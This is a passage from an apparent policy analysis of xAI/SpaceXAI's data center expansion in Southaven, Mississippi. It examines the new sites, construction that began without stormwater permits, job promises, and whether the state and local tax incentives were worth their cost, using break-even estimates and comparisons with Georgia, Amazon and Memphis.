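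Other local governments were moving in the opposite direction. Olive Branch passed significant restrictions on data centers on August 18, two weeks before Southaven's vote. In late September, The Daily Memphian's *A data-center moratorium in Memphis won't stop the booming SpaceXAI business* described construction continuing in DeSoto County, less than a mile from Memphis. If only one side of the state line has restrictions, developers may build on the other side, and Southaven's ordinance makes it easy to build there.

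### Gun Range and Spam

At the end of October, Musk wrote on X that Gun Range was "tracking to be operational by end of November and Spam in December." Harress reports that both will become part of Colossus 2, which now spans several sites along the state line. ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* (2026), a Russian report based on coverage by the trade publication Data Center Dynamics, places both in Southaven.

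Gun Range is probably the Tulane Road data center. The name suits a former police training ground, and the timing fits because the aldermen had approved the data center's design two months earlier. No official seems to have confirmed that the two are the same project.

According to Harress, Spam is named after the Spam meat plant that it will eventually replace. Its address does not appear to be public.

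The table below combines Strebig's list from September with Musk's later target dates.

| Data center | Latest reported status | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus | Running | 3231 Paul R. Lowry Road, Memphis |
| Colossus 2 | Running | 5420 Tulane Road, Memphis |
| Minihard | Under construction in September | 5414 Tulane Road, Memphis |
| MACROHARDRR | Under construction in September | 2400 Stateline Road, Southaven |
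| Gun Range | Due by the end of November | Probably 8425 Tulane Road, Southaven |
| Spam | Due in December | Southaven, address unknown |

This makes six data centers, three in each state. Harress also mentions a planned total of six, which supports the view that Gun Range and Tulane Road are the same site, since counting them separately would make seven.

Gun Range's target date had passed by early December, but there seems to be no confirmation that it opened. What happened at MACROHARDRR is a reason to be cautious about Musk's dates. To meet that date, SpaceXAI would have had to put up and equip a 660,000-square-foot building less than five months after inspectors found workers on the site.

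It is unclear whether the existing tax breaks cover either site. If MZX Tech's state certification names only MACROHARDRR, the company would need a new one for each added site, unless it persuaded the agency that the sites were expansions. None of the known MZX Tech items that went before the MDA's board mentions a second data center. It is also unclear whether the local fee-in-lieu agreements cover the added sites.

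If the exemption extends to both Gun Range and Spam, its cost could triple without another announcement by the governor. If each site receives 220,000 chips, equipping both would cost about $32 billion at Epoch AI's average cost per chip. Sales tax on that amount would be about $2.2 billion, twice the middle estimate for the original project. This is a rough upper figure, because Epoch's average includes some building costs and Musk did not assign the chips to particular buildings.

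More sites could follow. Royer (2026), in *3 homes, several acres in Southaven sold to SpaceXAI affiliate*, reported that the affiliate was still buying land near the company's Southaven complex in October. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, counted 3.6 gigawatts under construction across all of SpaceX's sites by early November and reported a target of about 13 gigawatts in 2027. Southaven may get only a small part of that growth, but its power plant and permissive zoning make it an obvious candidate for expansion.

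### Construction without water permits

Mississippi requires a company to get a permit before construction if rain could wash pollution from the site into public waters. The permit is meant to make builders control this runoff, which can carry soil, debris and chemicals into streams and drinking water.

MZX Tech applied for such permits in 2026. At a meeting on July 15, however, MDEQ learned that the company had already started building. Inspectors visited Southaven the next day and confirmed this. Records show that the work affected about 30 acres. On August 10, the agency sent MZX Tech two notices of violation.

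One of the sites was the old training ground, next to Horn Lake Creek. Inspectors wrote that "no steps have been taken to protect stormwater infrastructure" there and that the site lacked protection against blowing dust. At the other site, MACROHARDRR, they found "no controls around storm inlets." Rozier reported that the last construction stormwater permit for that property had expired in 2023.

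MDEQ wrote that both violations would be subject to the maximum penalty of $25,000 for each day that construction continued without a permit. SpaceX told investors in October that it might have to pay up to $6.1 million. MDEQ declined to confirm that figure, citing a policy of not commenting on pending cases.

The amount equals 244 days of penalties. If MDEQ counted only one site, that would cover January 1 to September 1, 2026, which fits the inspectors' estimate of when work began at MACROHARDRR. If it counted both sites separately, the penalties would cover an average of about four months at each. SpaceX does not seem to have explained its calculation.

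The company has not publicly disputed the violations. In its October 22 filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, it said it was cooperating with MDEQ and wanted to resolve both matters through "a single agreed order," a settlement negotiated with the regulator. *SpaceX AI in talks with Mississippi regulators over data center issues* (Udinmwen, 2026) also described the fines as a possibility still under discussion. The two sides had not announced an agreement by early November, and no later outcome appears to be public.

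Even the full fine would be a weak deterrent. SpaceX spent about $174 million a day on AI infrastructure in the second quarter, so $6.1 million is less than an hour's spending. On the August call, SpaceX told investors that new computing equipment was paying for itself in under a year. At that rate, waiting several weeks for a permit could easily cost the company more than $25,000 a day. An order to stop work would have mattered more, but the published details of the case include only fines.

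### Water supply, wastewater and roads

The stormwater case is about construction runoff. It does not settle how much water the finished data centers will use, where their wastewater will go or who will pay for the pipes. Cooling can require a lot of water, depending on the system, and SpaceXAI is planning three large data centers and a power plant in one part of the city.

The known parts of the deal do not assign these costs to anyone. The items involving MZX Tech in the MDA's board records cover taxes and the power plant bonds, but no grants or loans for water lines, sewers or roads. The $40 million from the land exchange is for police and fire facilities, not the utilities that the data centers need.

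| Item | Public commitment identified | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Police and fire training center | $40 million and 69 acres | MZX Tech, with responsibility for any overrun unclear |
| Water supply | None | Unclear |
| Wastewater treatment | None | Unclear |
| Roads | None | Unclear |

SpaceXAI may have agreed to pay for some of this work in a utility contract or as a condition of a building permit. If it has not, the city and its utility customers could have to pay for any upgrades through water and sewer charges and taxes. The reduced property tax payments would help, but if they follow the schedule in Southaven's earlier Medline draft, the first would arrive in 2028 at the earliest. The new buildings would need water and road access well before then.

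## How many jobs were promised and how many are required

The only job figure for MACROHARDRR that clearly has legal force is 20, the minimum in the state's data center law. Governor Reeves promised hundreds of permanent jobs. Staffing plans at other data centers make that believable for a $20 billion project, but no public document requires the company to create that many.

### Four job figures

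Governor Tate Reeves's office wrote in a press release that the project would create "hundreds of permanent jobs throughout DeSoto County." The release gave no exact number, wage or deadline. Because the promise covers the county rather than one building, it could include workers at the Stanton Road power plant and perhaps at data centers that Musk announced later.

At the event, Reeves went further and spoke of "hundreds of permanent jobs and thousands of indirect, subcontracting jobs," SuperTalk reported. The indirect jobs would mostly be at other companies, such as builders and suppliers. The AP's story in Newsday presented both figures as the governor's predictions.

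In November 2026, Harress gave a much lower figure, writing that the "broader Southaven development" would include six data centers and generate 100 jobs. Harress linked the number to a January 8 report, Mississippi Today's *Mississippi Marketplace*, which covered one new data center and a power plant. That report came out before Musk announced Gun Range or Spam. If the figure comes from January, it probably describes the original project and may have been a minimum, so it is too uncertain to treat as a forecast for the whole complex.

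Any company that wants the state exemption must by law create at least 20 full-time jobs. MZX Tech's unpublished performance agreement may set a higher number, so nobody outside the deal can tell how many jobs the company has to create. The local property tax agreements probably don't add a job target.

The agreement's definition of a job could matter as much as the number. SpaceXAI runs buildings on both sides of the state line, and it is unclear whether the 20 would include a technician who splits time between Memphis and Southaven, or a security guard who works full time at MACROHARDRR for an outside contractor.

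### What the required jobs must pay

The 20 jobs must pay an average of at least about $62,100 a year (125 percent of the state average of about $49,700), or just under $30 an hour for a 40-hour week.

That is a good wage by Mississippi standards but close to average for the Memphis area, where many of the workers are likely to live. Oligarch Watch's *Imported talent, local pollution*, a newsletter article critical of xAI, cites a federal figure that puts the area's mean wage at $27.96 an hour. The Mississippi minimum is about 7 percent higher.

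The legal salary minimum applies to the average, so some jobs can pay much less. Five engineers earning $125,000 and 15 other workers earning about $41,200 would together meet it. The minimum wouldn't necessarily apply to contractors' employees. Reeves's office did not give a salary for the hundreds of jobs it announced.

### Why a data center employs so few people

Most of the money in an AI data center goes into hardware that runs with little human attention. Epoch AI's estimate implies that one installed chip costs about $73,000, which is more than a year's pay at the Mississippi minimum. A company can therefore spend billions on a building without needing many more people to run it.

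Kartik Hosanagar, who directs AI research at the Wharton School, said in WBHM's *Data centers bring billions to Mississippi. Are the investments worth the risk?* (2025) that a software company investing $100 million could create about as many jobs as the $10 billion data center campus planned in Meridian. He said this is because the software company would spend a much larger share of its money on people.

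Factories also employ more people than data centers. Tommy Battle, the mayor of Huntsville, Alabama, told WBHM that the Mazda-Toyota plant near his city had about 4,000 workers, while many data centers had about 180 and often used seven times as much energy.

Electricians, plumbers, and heating and cooling specialists do much of the work of building a data center, according to Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, who was interviewed for *How many jobs do data centers create?* (Skinner, 2026). Once it opens, a data center needs network operators, cybersecurity staff, maintenance workers and security officers. The researchers who develop Grok can use the computers from another state.

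Meta expects more than 4,000 workers at the peak of construction on its data center in El Paso, Texas, but only a little over 300 permanent employees. Amazon plans 2,250 construction jobs and 750 full-time positions in northwest Louisiana, a smaller gap. If MACROHARDRR ended up with 300 permanent workers, those ratios would imply between 900 and 4,000 construction jobs. Reeves's claim of "thousands" of jobs is plausible on that basis, but most of them would end when construction did.

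In Southaven, that could take years. An electrician who finishes at MACROHARDRR might move on to Gun Range and then Spam, and have steady work for as long as SpaceXAI keeps expanding. Contract work can also outlast construction, since a data center needs guards and cleaners for as long as it runs. But a contractor can lose its contract, and the state's job requirement may not protect the contractor's employees.

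Gerard Gilbert, chairman of the business group Innovate Mississippi, predicted that the Meridian campus would attract technology companies. Hosanagar said this was possible but not guaranteed. Part of the argument is that companies get faster responses from nearby computers. That matters less for a site that trains AI models, because training can run for weeks and sending the results to California adds only a small delay.

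### How $20 billion compares with the number of jobs

The announced investment per permanent job depends heavily on which job figure is right. The table uses 300 as one possible reading of "hundreds." The payroll column assumes that every job pays $62,100.

| Permanent jobs | Investment per job | Annual payroll |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $1 billion | $1.2 million |
| 100 | $200 million | $6.2 million |
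| 300 | $67 million | $18.6 million |

Other projects help show which row is most realistic. The Mississippi governor's office says AVAIO Digital's planned campus in Brandon will create at least 60 direct jobs (*AVAIO Digital to locate $6 billion data center campus in Rankin County*, 2025). For the Compass campus in Meridian, the table below uses a local development official's estimate of 40 to 50 workers in each of eight buildings.

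| Project | Announced investment | Permanent jobs | Investment per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVAIO, Brandon | $6 billion | At least 60 | Up to $100 million |
| Meta, El Paso | $10 billion | More than 300 | About $33 million |
| Compass, Meridian | $10 billion | 320 to 400 | $25 million to $31 million |
| Amazon, northwest Louisiana | $18 billion | 750 | $24 million |

At these rates, a $20 billion project would employ between 200 and about 830 people, which supports Reeves's "hundreds" and suggests that 100 is low. But all the job figures are plans or estimates, and the rate per dollar may overstate xAI's hiring because the company is putting so much expensive equipment into one building. At the Compass rate per building, MACROHARDRR would need only about 50 workers, although it is probably larger than a typical Compass building.

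The Compass project also shows why it helps to separate the types of jobs. The Mississippi governor's office, in *Compass Datacenters project generates $10 billion investment in Lauderdale County* (2025), promised "thousands of direct and indirect jobs," but no more than 400 people were expected to work in the eight buildings.

Investment per job measures xAI's spending, not the public cost of each job. A high figure could be good for Southaven if the company paid ordinary taxes, because the city would gain a lot of taxable property without many new residents who needed schools and roads. The tax breaks weaken that advantage by exempting much of the property or reducing the tax on it.

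If xAI installs $15 billion of equipment and pays the minimum property tax, the state and local governments would waive about $1.6 billion in tax over the first five years. That is roughly $80 million per job if xAI creates 20 jobs, $16 million if it creates 100, and $5.3 million if it creates 300. Even with 300 jobs, the tax relief would be about $1.1 million per job each year, 17 times the minimum average salary.

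This gross figure doesn't subtract the roughly $273 million in property tax that xAI would still pay over the same period, and it counts all of the waived tax as lost, even if the company would have gone elsewhere without the incentives. The comparison still shows how little the tax breaks depend on hiring. If SpaceXAI replaced all its chips after five years and kept the same staff, the sales tax waived per job would double.

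### Who SpaceXAI has hired

SpaceXAI does not seem to have published a headcount for Southaven, although the MDA should eventually have one from MZX Tech's annual filings.

xAI's public job figures cover the wider Memphis area. Briefly's *Elon Musk's xAI celebrates nearly 3,000 headcount at Memphis site* quotes an X post in which xAI wrote that it employed "almost 3,000 locally." That is far more than the "up to 500" jobs the Greater Memphis Chamber promised for the first phase there in *xAI Marks Its Spot in Memphis*.

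xAI's page *Why we chose Memphis* promises "hundreds of permanent jobs in the greater Memphis community and across Tennessee," so it would be a mistake to treat all 3,000 as permanent data center jobs. The 3,000 figure may include construction workers, or the page may be out of date. Some of the "hundreds" could also be the same jobs that Reeves promised DeSoto County, since people often count Southaven as part of greater Memphis.

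In March 2026, xAI pledged on X to employ thousands of people from both sides of the state line, according to Basenor's *xAI to Create Thousands of Jobs in Memphis Region* (2026), a post on a Tesla accessories seller's blog. The post did not divide the jobs between Mississippi and Tennessee or between permanent and temporary work.

In September, SpaceXAI was advertising more than 100 jobs in Memphis and Southaven, in engineering, food service, power plant operations and law, according to The Daily Memphian's *SpaceXAI posts more than 100 jobs in Memphis area*. These openings were across both cities, so they do not confirm the separate figure of 100 jobs for Southaven.

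Several of the company's Southaven postings that summer were for managing construction:

- SpaceXAI's *Project Manager, Construction* (2026), posted in June
- xAI's *Program Manager, Data Center Construction* (2026), posted in July for Southaven and Memphis
- SpaceXAI's *Construction Superintendent* (2026), posted in August

By contrast, SpaceXAI's *Manager, Data Center Facilities* (2026), posted in August, advertised a job in Memphis helping to run the finished buildings. Four advertisements are a small sample, but they fit what inspectors and reporters found in Southaven, where MACROHARDRR was still under construction. They also show that a job on SpaceXAI's payroll is not necessarily permanent, since a construction superintendent may be a direct employee whose work ends when the company stops building.

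### Local workers and training

It is unclear how many of the jobs have gone to local people. Oligarch Watch looked at 99 LinkedIn profiles of people working at Colossus in Memphis and concluded that at least 53 had not already been living in the area. LinkedIn is a poor sample because engineers are more likely than electricians or cooks to have a profile. The count also covers Memphis rather than Southaven.

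Supporters give a much higher local share. *SpaceXAI has become a major force for good in Memphis* (SmokingJoe, 2026), a post on a conservative forum, reposts a list from a pro-Musk X account that puts the share of construction workers from the Memphis community at 80 percent. The list doesn't explain how the figure was calculated. Both claims could be roughly right if the company hired builders locally and brought in specialists from elsewhere.

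Other signs suggest that SpaceXAI has had trouble finding enough people nearby. In October it offered existing employees extra pay for six-week assignments in Memphis and Southaven, and Mayor Musselwhite said some of the homes near the power plant would house incoming workers. West told Skinner that data center companies like to hire locally to build goodwill but look farther away when they can't find the workers they need.

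Training could raise the share of jobs that go to local workers. Meridian Community College and Compass have created a 15-week program to prepare students for data center careers, according to Our Tupelo's *Data centers shaping state politics and workforce*. But Meridian is in eastern Mississippi, far from Southaven, and xAI is not a partner in the program. xAI does not appear to have announced a similar program in DeSoto County, even though the local community college would receive part of the company's property tax payments.

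New employees may also choose to live in Tennessee. The list that SmokingJoe reposted describes signing bonuses of $25,000 for people who move to Shelby County, which includes Memphis, and $10,000 for those who move to nearby Mississippi or Arkansas. If those amounts are correct, SpaceXAI was offering new hires more to live in Tennessee. A Southaven job held by someone living in Memphis would still count toward Reeves's promise, but more of that worker's spending on housing and groceries would go to Memphis.

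## How officials justified the deal and whether the case holds

Mississippi officials gave four main reasons for xAI's incentives: the data center would bring in tax revenue, the company got the same terms as its competitors, the state won the project by moving quickly, and Mississippi gave up only taxes it would never have collected otherwise. The case depends heavily on the last claim. The incentives cost the public little if they brought xAI to Southaven, but if xAI would have come anyway, state and local governments may give up about $1.6 billion over five years without gaining anything in return. On those estimates, the incentives were worth offering only if there was more than an 85 percent chance that they decided the location, which is unlikely because xAI already had sites nearby.

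### New tax revenue

In January, Governor Tate Reeves's office said xAI's taxes would help pay for police, firefighters, health services, education and parks. A city can gain a lot from a data center even with a tax discount, because the equipment is valuable and the small staff needs few services. Southaven's share of the first full property tax payment could equal a quarter of its annual budget. Meridian's mayor, Percy Bland, expects even more from the Compass campus. He told a legislative task force in July that the city's budget would double over eight to ten years, Lin reports.

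The Data Center Coalition makes the same argument for the industry. Dan Diorio, its vice president of state policy, told Lin that the local taxes and business activity that data centers generate "far outweigh the cost" of sales tax exemptions. A report the coalition commissioned from the accounting firm PwC estimated that Mississippi's data centers made $141 million in direct state and local tax payments in 2024. But Our Tupelo points out that none of the state's large data centers was operating then. The estimate therefore doesn't show what a huge AI data center with xAI's tax breaks will pay.

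Kasia Tarczynska of Good Jobs First objected that equipment is the most expensive part of a data center, so exempting it means "abating the majority of taxes." John Mozena, president of the Center for Economic Accountability, a group critical of business subsidies, called it "deeply irresponsible" to give up a decade of tax revenue so that politicians could boast about high-tech jobs.

Diorio and Tarczynska can both be right, because Diorio is counting the taxes data centers pay and Tarczynska is counting those they don't. The difference is partly about which government gets the money. Most of xAI's payments will probably be property tax, which goes to the city, county and schools. The state gives up the most tax revenue and gets much less back.

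Andy Gipson, the agriculture commissioner and a Republican candidate for governor in 2027, is one of the few statewide officials who have questioned the tradeoff. He calls data centers one of voters' top concerns and wants more transparency from them. Officials used revenue from xAI to justify the deal but did not publish an amount, so a revenue forecast would be an obvious first step.

In *Slimantics*, newspaper columnist Smith (2026) calls Mississippi's tax breaks "bribery" and proposes that data center companies pay their full taxes and commit to staying for 20 years. The 20-year commitment would address a weakness in the revenue argument. Servers last about five years, so xAI could leave when its ten-year exemption ends without abandoning much valuable equipment. Most of its property tax payments would then stop.

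### No special treatment

MDA director Bill Cork said xAI was using "the same incentives that other small and large data centers are taking" and that these were "already on the books," according to Corder and Tyson.

Cork is right about the state exemption. The Office of Governor Tate Reeves announced the same ten-year tax breaks for Compass, along with state help to prepare the site. AVAIO also got the exemption, and the state had already helped develop the industrial park where it is building, according to the governor's office. The MDA's known records list no similar help for xAI, so the company may have received less help with its site than its competitors did.

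A standard program also limits bargaining, because even a company offering a record investment can't negotiate a better state tax rate unless legislators pass a new law, as they did for Amazon.

Cork's argument is weaker for the local agreements. State law set the minimum payment, but Southaven and DeSoto County chose the size of the discount and could have asked xAI for the full tax.

Equal treatment also doesn't resolve the objection that the program is too generous to everyone. The Center for Economic Accountability, an advocacy group, lists "Mississippi's 10-year state tax holiday for data centers" as the 2025 winner of its annual award for the worst economic development deal. Lin reports that the award was for the Compass project, but the objection applies equally to xAI. The award reflects the group's opinion and doesn't measure the program's cost.

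### Speed, certainty and national security

Cork credited the state's "speed, certainty and readiness" with attracting projects like xAI's. Musk thanked Reeves for supporting construction "at warp speed." Mayor Musselwhite promised that Southaven would always be "poised and prepared" to showcase xAI's operations, SuperTalk reported.

Opening a few months earlier could easily have mattered more to xAI than the tax exemption. SpaceX told investors that new computing equipment pays for itself in under a year. At that rate, $15 billion of equipment would bring in at least $1.25 billion a month, more than the estimated $1.05 billion in sales tax that xAI saves on it. However, a delay would postpone some of that income rather than eliminate it, and the payback claim is SpaceX's own.

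This is good evidence for Cork's account of why xAI chose Mississippi, but it undermines the case for the tax breaks, because a state can process applications quickly without waiving taxes. Reeves nearly made the same point in January, when he said "the major incentive" for xAI was that Mississippi was open for business.

A stronger argument for the exemption itself is that it gives companies certainty. Companies plan data centers years ahead, and *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (Justice and Shepherd, 2025), a study for Georgia's state auditors, reports that industry representatives described a tax break's end date as one of its most important features. Mississippi's program has no closing date for new applicants, so a company that meets the published minimums can count on the exemption before it buys a building.

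The state's speed also had costs for the neighbors, who lived beside dozens of gas turbines that the state had allowed without air permits.

By November, Reeves was defending data centers on broader grounds. Voters had just opposed data center expansion in 52 of 53 ballot measures across the country, according to *Mississippi gov. says AI infrastructure messaging went sour* (Rogelberg, 2026). Reeves told a Fortune conference that anyone who had used a phone that day had used a data center. He also cited the federal government's view that certain data centers are important to national security, adding, "I take them at their word."

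Even if both points are true, they don't explain why Mississippi should waive its taxes. People across the country use AI and benefit from national defense, while the state's residents pay for the exemption. The military could also use the same chips just as well if they were in Tennessee.

Reeves also said that foreign adversaries were using social media to make data centers unpopular. Rogelberg notes that supporters of this theory have offered little evidence. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, told Fortune that anyone who doubted the opposition was local should attend a town hall. The Southaven residents who opposed xAI's power plant complained about noise and pollution near their homes.

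Reeves accepted that noise and water use were legitimate questions and suggested putting data centers in industrial parks. That would help with future projects, but xAI's power plant is already next to a neighborhood.

### Did the state give up anything?

The MDA's most important argument is that waived taxes are "revenue the state would not have collected if the company had located elsewhere." In its statement to Lin, the agency called the incentive "the entry fee for a competition that Mississippi did not design." Tarczynska replied that officials often subsidize "projects that would happen even without these subsidies."

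A calculation shows how sure the state needs to be that the incentives decided the location. Let p be the probability that they did, R the taxes xAI pays minus the project's public costs, and E the taxes that state and local governments give up.

- If the incentives decided the location, the public gains R, because it would otherwise have had no project to tax.
- If xAI would have come anyway, the public loses E, because it could have collected that money too.

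The incentives pay off on average if the expected gain, pR, is greater than the expected loss, (1 − p)E. They break even when p is E/(R + E). If R is $300 million and E is $700 million, the break-even chance is 70 percent, because 70 percent of $300 million and 30 percent of $700 million are both $210 million.

The MDA's statement applies only if the company would have gone elsewhere without the tax breaks. Treating all the waived tax as uncollectible assumes a 100 percent chance that it would have done so.

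The next table uses the middle estimate of $15 billion of equipment over five years and the assumption that xAI pays one-third of its property tax, the legal minimum. Except in the illustration, the figures don't subtract public costs, because officials haven't published them.

| Case | Taxes paid (R) | Taxes given up (E) | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | $300 million | $700 million | 70% |
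| State exemption and local reduction | $273 million | $1.6 billion | 85% |
| The same, plus state revenue like that forecast for Amazon | $365 million | $1.6 billion | 81% |
| State exemption with full property tax | $818 million | $1.05 billion | 56% |

The 85 percent figure is fairly stable. If xAI replaced all its chips after five years at the same price, the taxes paid and the taxes waived would both double, so the break-even chance would stay the same. Counting other state revenue makes only a small difference. The Amazon row is based on the state economist's office's forecast for a project with more jobs, so it is probably generous to xAI. Counting public costs or the health damage from the power plant would raise the figure, although the plant also serves Tennessee.

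The table leaves out wages, which officials would reasonably count as a benefit. If xAI employed 300 people at the minimum average salary, it would pay them about $93 million over five years. Adding all of that to the Amazon row would lower the break-even chance to about 78 percent. Counting the full amount is generous to the deal, because many of those workers would have had other jobs.

The reduced property tax makes the deal much harder to justify. With only the state exemption, the break-even chance would be 56 percent, because local governments would collect the full $818 million. With both tax breaks, Mississippi gives up more revenue and collects less from the project it attracts.

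### Georgia's estimate

Georgia offers the best nearby evidence on p. Justice and Shepherd, researchers at the University of Georgia, estimated in December 2025 that Georgia's sales tax exemption was responsible for 30 percent of data center activity in the state. The other 70 percent would have happened anyway. (The match with the 70 percent break-even figure is a coincidence, and the two numbers mean nearly opposite things.)

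If there was a 30 percent chance that the two tax breaks decided xAI's choice of location, they would cost the public an expected $1 billion or so over five years. The deal would break even only if xAI paid about $2.33 in tax, after subtracting public costs, for every $1 it was excused from paying.

The researchers reached the 30 percent figure using a database of data centers throughout the United States and a statistical model that controlled for electricity prices, wages, the supply of workers and lasting differences between places. They measured activity at each data center by its employment, which they estimated from floor area. The result is therefore less informative about AI data centers, which can hold far more expensive equipment than other data centers of the same size.

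In 2022, the same institute lacked data from Georgia and instead used an estimate from Virginia that tax exemptions were responsible for 90 percent of data center construction. At that rate, xAI's deal would have an expected gain of about $86 million before public costs. The newer estimate deserves more weight because the researchers had records on 34 data centers that had used or applied for Georgia's exemption. Still, the result calls for some caution because it reverses depending on which edition of the study is used.

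A mistake by Georgia's auditors shows how much the claimed benefits depend on the percentage of data center jobs attributed to the exemption. Their original summary credited the exemption with 28,350 construction jobs and 5,471 operating jobs. In January they cut the figures to 8,505 and 1,641 without explaining the error, according to GPB (2026). The new figures are 30 percent of the old ones, so the auditors had evidently credited the exemption with every data center job, including those that would have existed without it.

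The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' revised summary, *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025), estimates that the state's data center exemption waived $474.2 million in state tax in fiscal 2025. Data centers that came because of the exemption brought in $41.5 million in other state taxes. Justice and Shepherd subtract that revenue and report a loss of about $433 million. However, they estimate that 30 percent of the waived tax was never collectible. Leaving it out reduces the loss to about $290 million, which is still seven times the revenue gained.

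The waived tax may be higher than the auditors thought. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DATA SURGE* (2026) reports that the governor's budget office put the savings above $1 billion for the same fiscal year. That figure covers two exemption programs and may include local sales tax, so it isn't directly comparable to the auditors' figure.

Supporters can point to a more favorable result in the same study. Through 2030, Justice and Shepherd project $2.86 of added economic value for each $1 of forgone revenue, compared with about $1.32 if the state collected the money and spent it on public services. Most of the difference comes from construction. xAI retrofitted an existing building and will probably spend most of its money on chips made elsewhere, so the boost per dollar should be smaller in Southaven. Some of that boost would also go to workers and suppliers in Tennessee.

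The 30 percent estimate could be too low for Compass or AVAIO, because incentives may influence a typical data center project more in Mississippi than in Georgia. Atlanta is an established market whose trained builders and suppliers attract companies whatever the tax rate, and Mississippi has fewer of these advantages. xAI is a different case because it had already built its own cluster next to Southaven.

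The study also couldn't estimate how often local property tax reductions determine where a project is built. In its sample of four large projects around Atlanta, local governments waived an average of 17.3 percent of the property tax, much less than the maximum of two-thirds that Mississippi law let Southaven and DeSoto County waive.

### Why xAI might have come anyway

Justice and Shepherd write that companies usually consider tax incentives last, after they have narrowed their choices by disaster risk, infrastructure, and the cost and availability of electricity. Incentives can still decide between the sites that remain, but xAI probably had very few left to choose from.

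xAI had been generating power at Stanton Road since the summer of 2025, months before the MDA approved any of the company's known incentives. Bloomberg reported that the building it chose for MACROHARDRR adjoins Colossus 2. A site in another part of the country would have offered neither the shared cluster nor the power plant, however low its taxes.

xAI may have bought the building because it expected to get the state tax exemption. The company owned the building before the governor's announcement, so the announcement can't have persuaded it to buy. But the MDA had already considered xAI's application by then, and the terms of the exemption were public. The purchase date is therefore only weak evidence that the tax break didn't influence xAI.

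xAI's earlier decision in Memphis is more telling. It didn't seek local tax incentives for its first data center there. A person familiar with the matter said that the company was already in Memphis and an incentive wasn't needed to attract it, according to Surrett and Hardiman, in *XAI will not seek local tax incentives*. By late 2025, the same could be said of the area around Stateline Road.

Musk's companies accept tax breaks and seek them even where they are already established. Mathews (2025), in *Elon Musk’s xAI is buying equipment—and getting a tax break*, reported that xAI was getting one on equipment for X's data center in Atlanta. SpaceX is now seeking a property tax reduction for a $24 billion data center in Starbase, Texas, where the company is based. Two of the three city commissioners who will consider the request on December 9 are SpaceX executives, according to Hiar and Webb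 (2026), in *Musk seeking tax breaks for $24B data center in SpaceX’s hometown*. Such a request shows that the company wants the tax break, but not that it would build elsewhere without it.

The officials' best argument is that xAI could have built in Tennessee instead. Tennessee has its own sales tax exemption for data centers that invest at least $100 million over three years and create 15 full-time jobs, according to States Newsroom's *Nashville lawmaker proposes pause on data center tax exemptions* (2026). If Mississippi had charged sales tax, xAI could have put the same chips in Memphis, close to the same power plant, and perhaps saved about $1 billion. It had room to build more there, since it was also working on Minihard, a data center beside Colossus 2.

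This argument supports the state exemption much better than the local property tax cut. Memphis hadn't formally offered xAI lower property taxes, so Southaven had no known local discount to match. The county and city might have kept the project while charging considerably more than one-third of the normal tax.

A 50 percent chance that the full package decided the location would be a generous estimate. That is far below the 85 percent needed to justify both tax breaks, but close to the 56 percent needed to justify the state exemption alone. A smaller package could therefore have been defensible, even though the full one probably wasn't.

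Future projects may call for a different judgment. Lin reports that Illinois paused its data center incentives in June and that the governor of Texas has suggested repealing that state's sales tax exemption. If enough states cut their incentives, Mississippi could offer smaller ones and lose fewer projects than it would now. But SpaceXAI has since planned two more data centers in Southaven, and officials could argue that favorable tax policy encouraged it to keep building there.

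### Amazon's 2024 package

Amazon's package was more generous than xAI's in several ways, but it had clearer conditions. Besides the permanent sales tax exemption for equipment, the Mississippi Legislature's *Senate Bill 2001* (2024) exempts Amazon's electricity and fuel and gives the company an income tax exemption. Legislators also approved $44 million in spending, mostly for workforce training, and a $215 million loan to Madison County for infrastructure.

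In return, the law requires 1,000 jobs that pay an average of at least 125 percent of the state wage. The law's reduced franchise tax arrangement can also be cut or suspended if jobs fall below the agreed number. The MDA told Lin that Amazon has to perform each year to receive the next year's benefits.

Madison County also requires Amazon to create 700 jobs by 2036, keep them for five years, and invest $10 billion by 2030. If Amazon falls short, it must make larger payments in lieu of property tax.

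The county also published a forecast of Amazon's payments. It estimates that Amazon will pay $28 million in 2027 for its first five data centers, and more as other buildings open. It expects the county, schools, city and community college to receive a total of more than $1 billion over ten years. Residents can compare each payment with that forecast, but no amount has been published for Southaven.

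The state's return looks much smaller. The state economist's office expected Amazon's initial project to bring in $41.3 million in state revenue during construction and $153.7 million in its first 15 years of operation. Exempting $2.8 billion of equipment from the 7 percent sales tax would offset that total of $195 million. As with xAI, most of the financial benefit goes to local governments while the state gives up the sales tax.

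The incentives may have been more decisive for Amazon, since no existing cluster seems to have tied the company to Madison County. But when Amazon later chose Vicksburg for another campus, the governor's office announcement *Governor Tate Reeves announces Amazon plans to invest $3 billion in Vicksburg* (2025) called Entergy's commitment to supply power a key factor. The state extended the 2024 incentives to that project, which promised only 200 direct jobs.

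Amazon's example shows that a Mississippi county could publish its forecast and tie a data center's property tax to jobs and investment, and still get the project. It doesn't show that xAI should have had a special law, and Mississippi may well save money by limiting xAI's exemption to ten years.

### What xAI pays in Memphis

xAI has no formal property tax reduction in Memphis, so it pays the normal tax rate. But officials have applied that rate to a surprisingly low valuation.

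In April 2025, xAI was expected to pay the city and county a combined total of more than $30 million in property taxes, according to The Daily Memphian's *Here’s what xAI will pay in property taxes* (2025). The newspaper found that this was far less than xAI's reported investment implied and amounted to a tax break. Officials were taxing an investment of $2.2 billion, compared with the $12 billion the Greater Memphis Chamber had advertised. Local tax officials said they had worked with the company to shield equipment from tax, according to passages quoted in 512 Pixels' *xAI Paying Far Less in Local Taxes Than Forecasted*.

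The amounts collected were a little lower than that forecast. xAI paid Shelby County $12.5 million in property tax for 2025, the Daily Memphian reported. Memphis has not published as clear a figure, but it must spend 25 percent of xAI's property tax near the data center, and the Memphis Flyer put that share at $3,259,282 for fiscal 2026. The city's full amount was therefore about $13 million, close to the $12 million it had projected. Together, the city and county received about $25.5 million.

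The county's share alone should rise to about the projected $28 million as Colossus 2 is added to the tax rolls. Hardiman (2026), in *XAI properties appraised at $3.5 billion, documents show*, reported that the two data centers had a combined appraisal of $3.5 billion in March 2026. Epoch AI later estimated the campus's capital cost at $48.7 billion, far more than the appraisal, though the figures aren't directly comparable because equipment loses value and xAI may have installed much of it after the assessment date.

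xAI pays the normal property tax, but it is unclear whether it also pays sales tax on its Memphis chips. Tennessee has issued 25 data center sales tax exemptions and won't identify the companies that hold them, States Newsroom reports.

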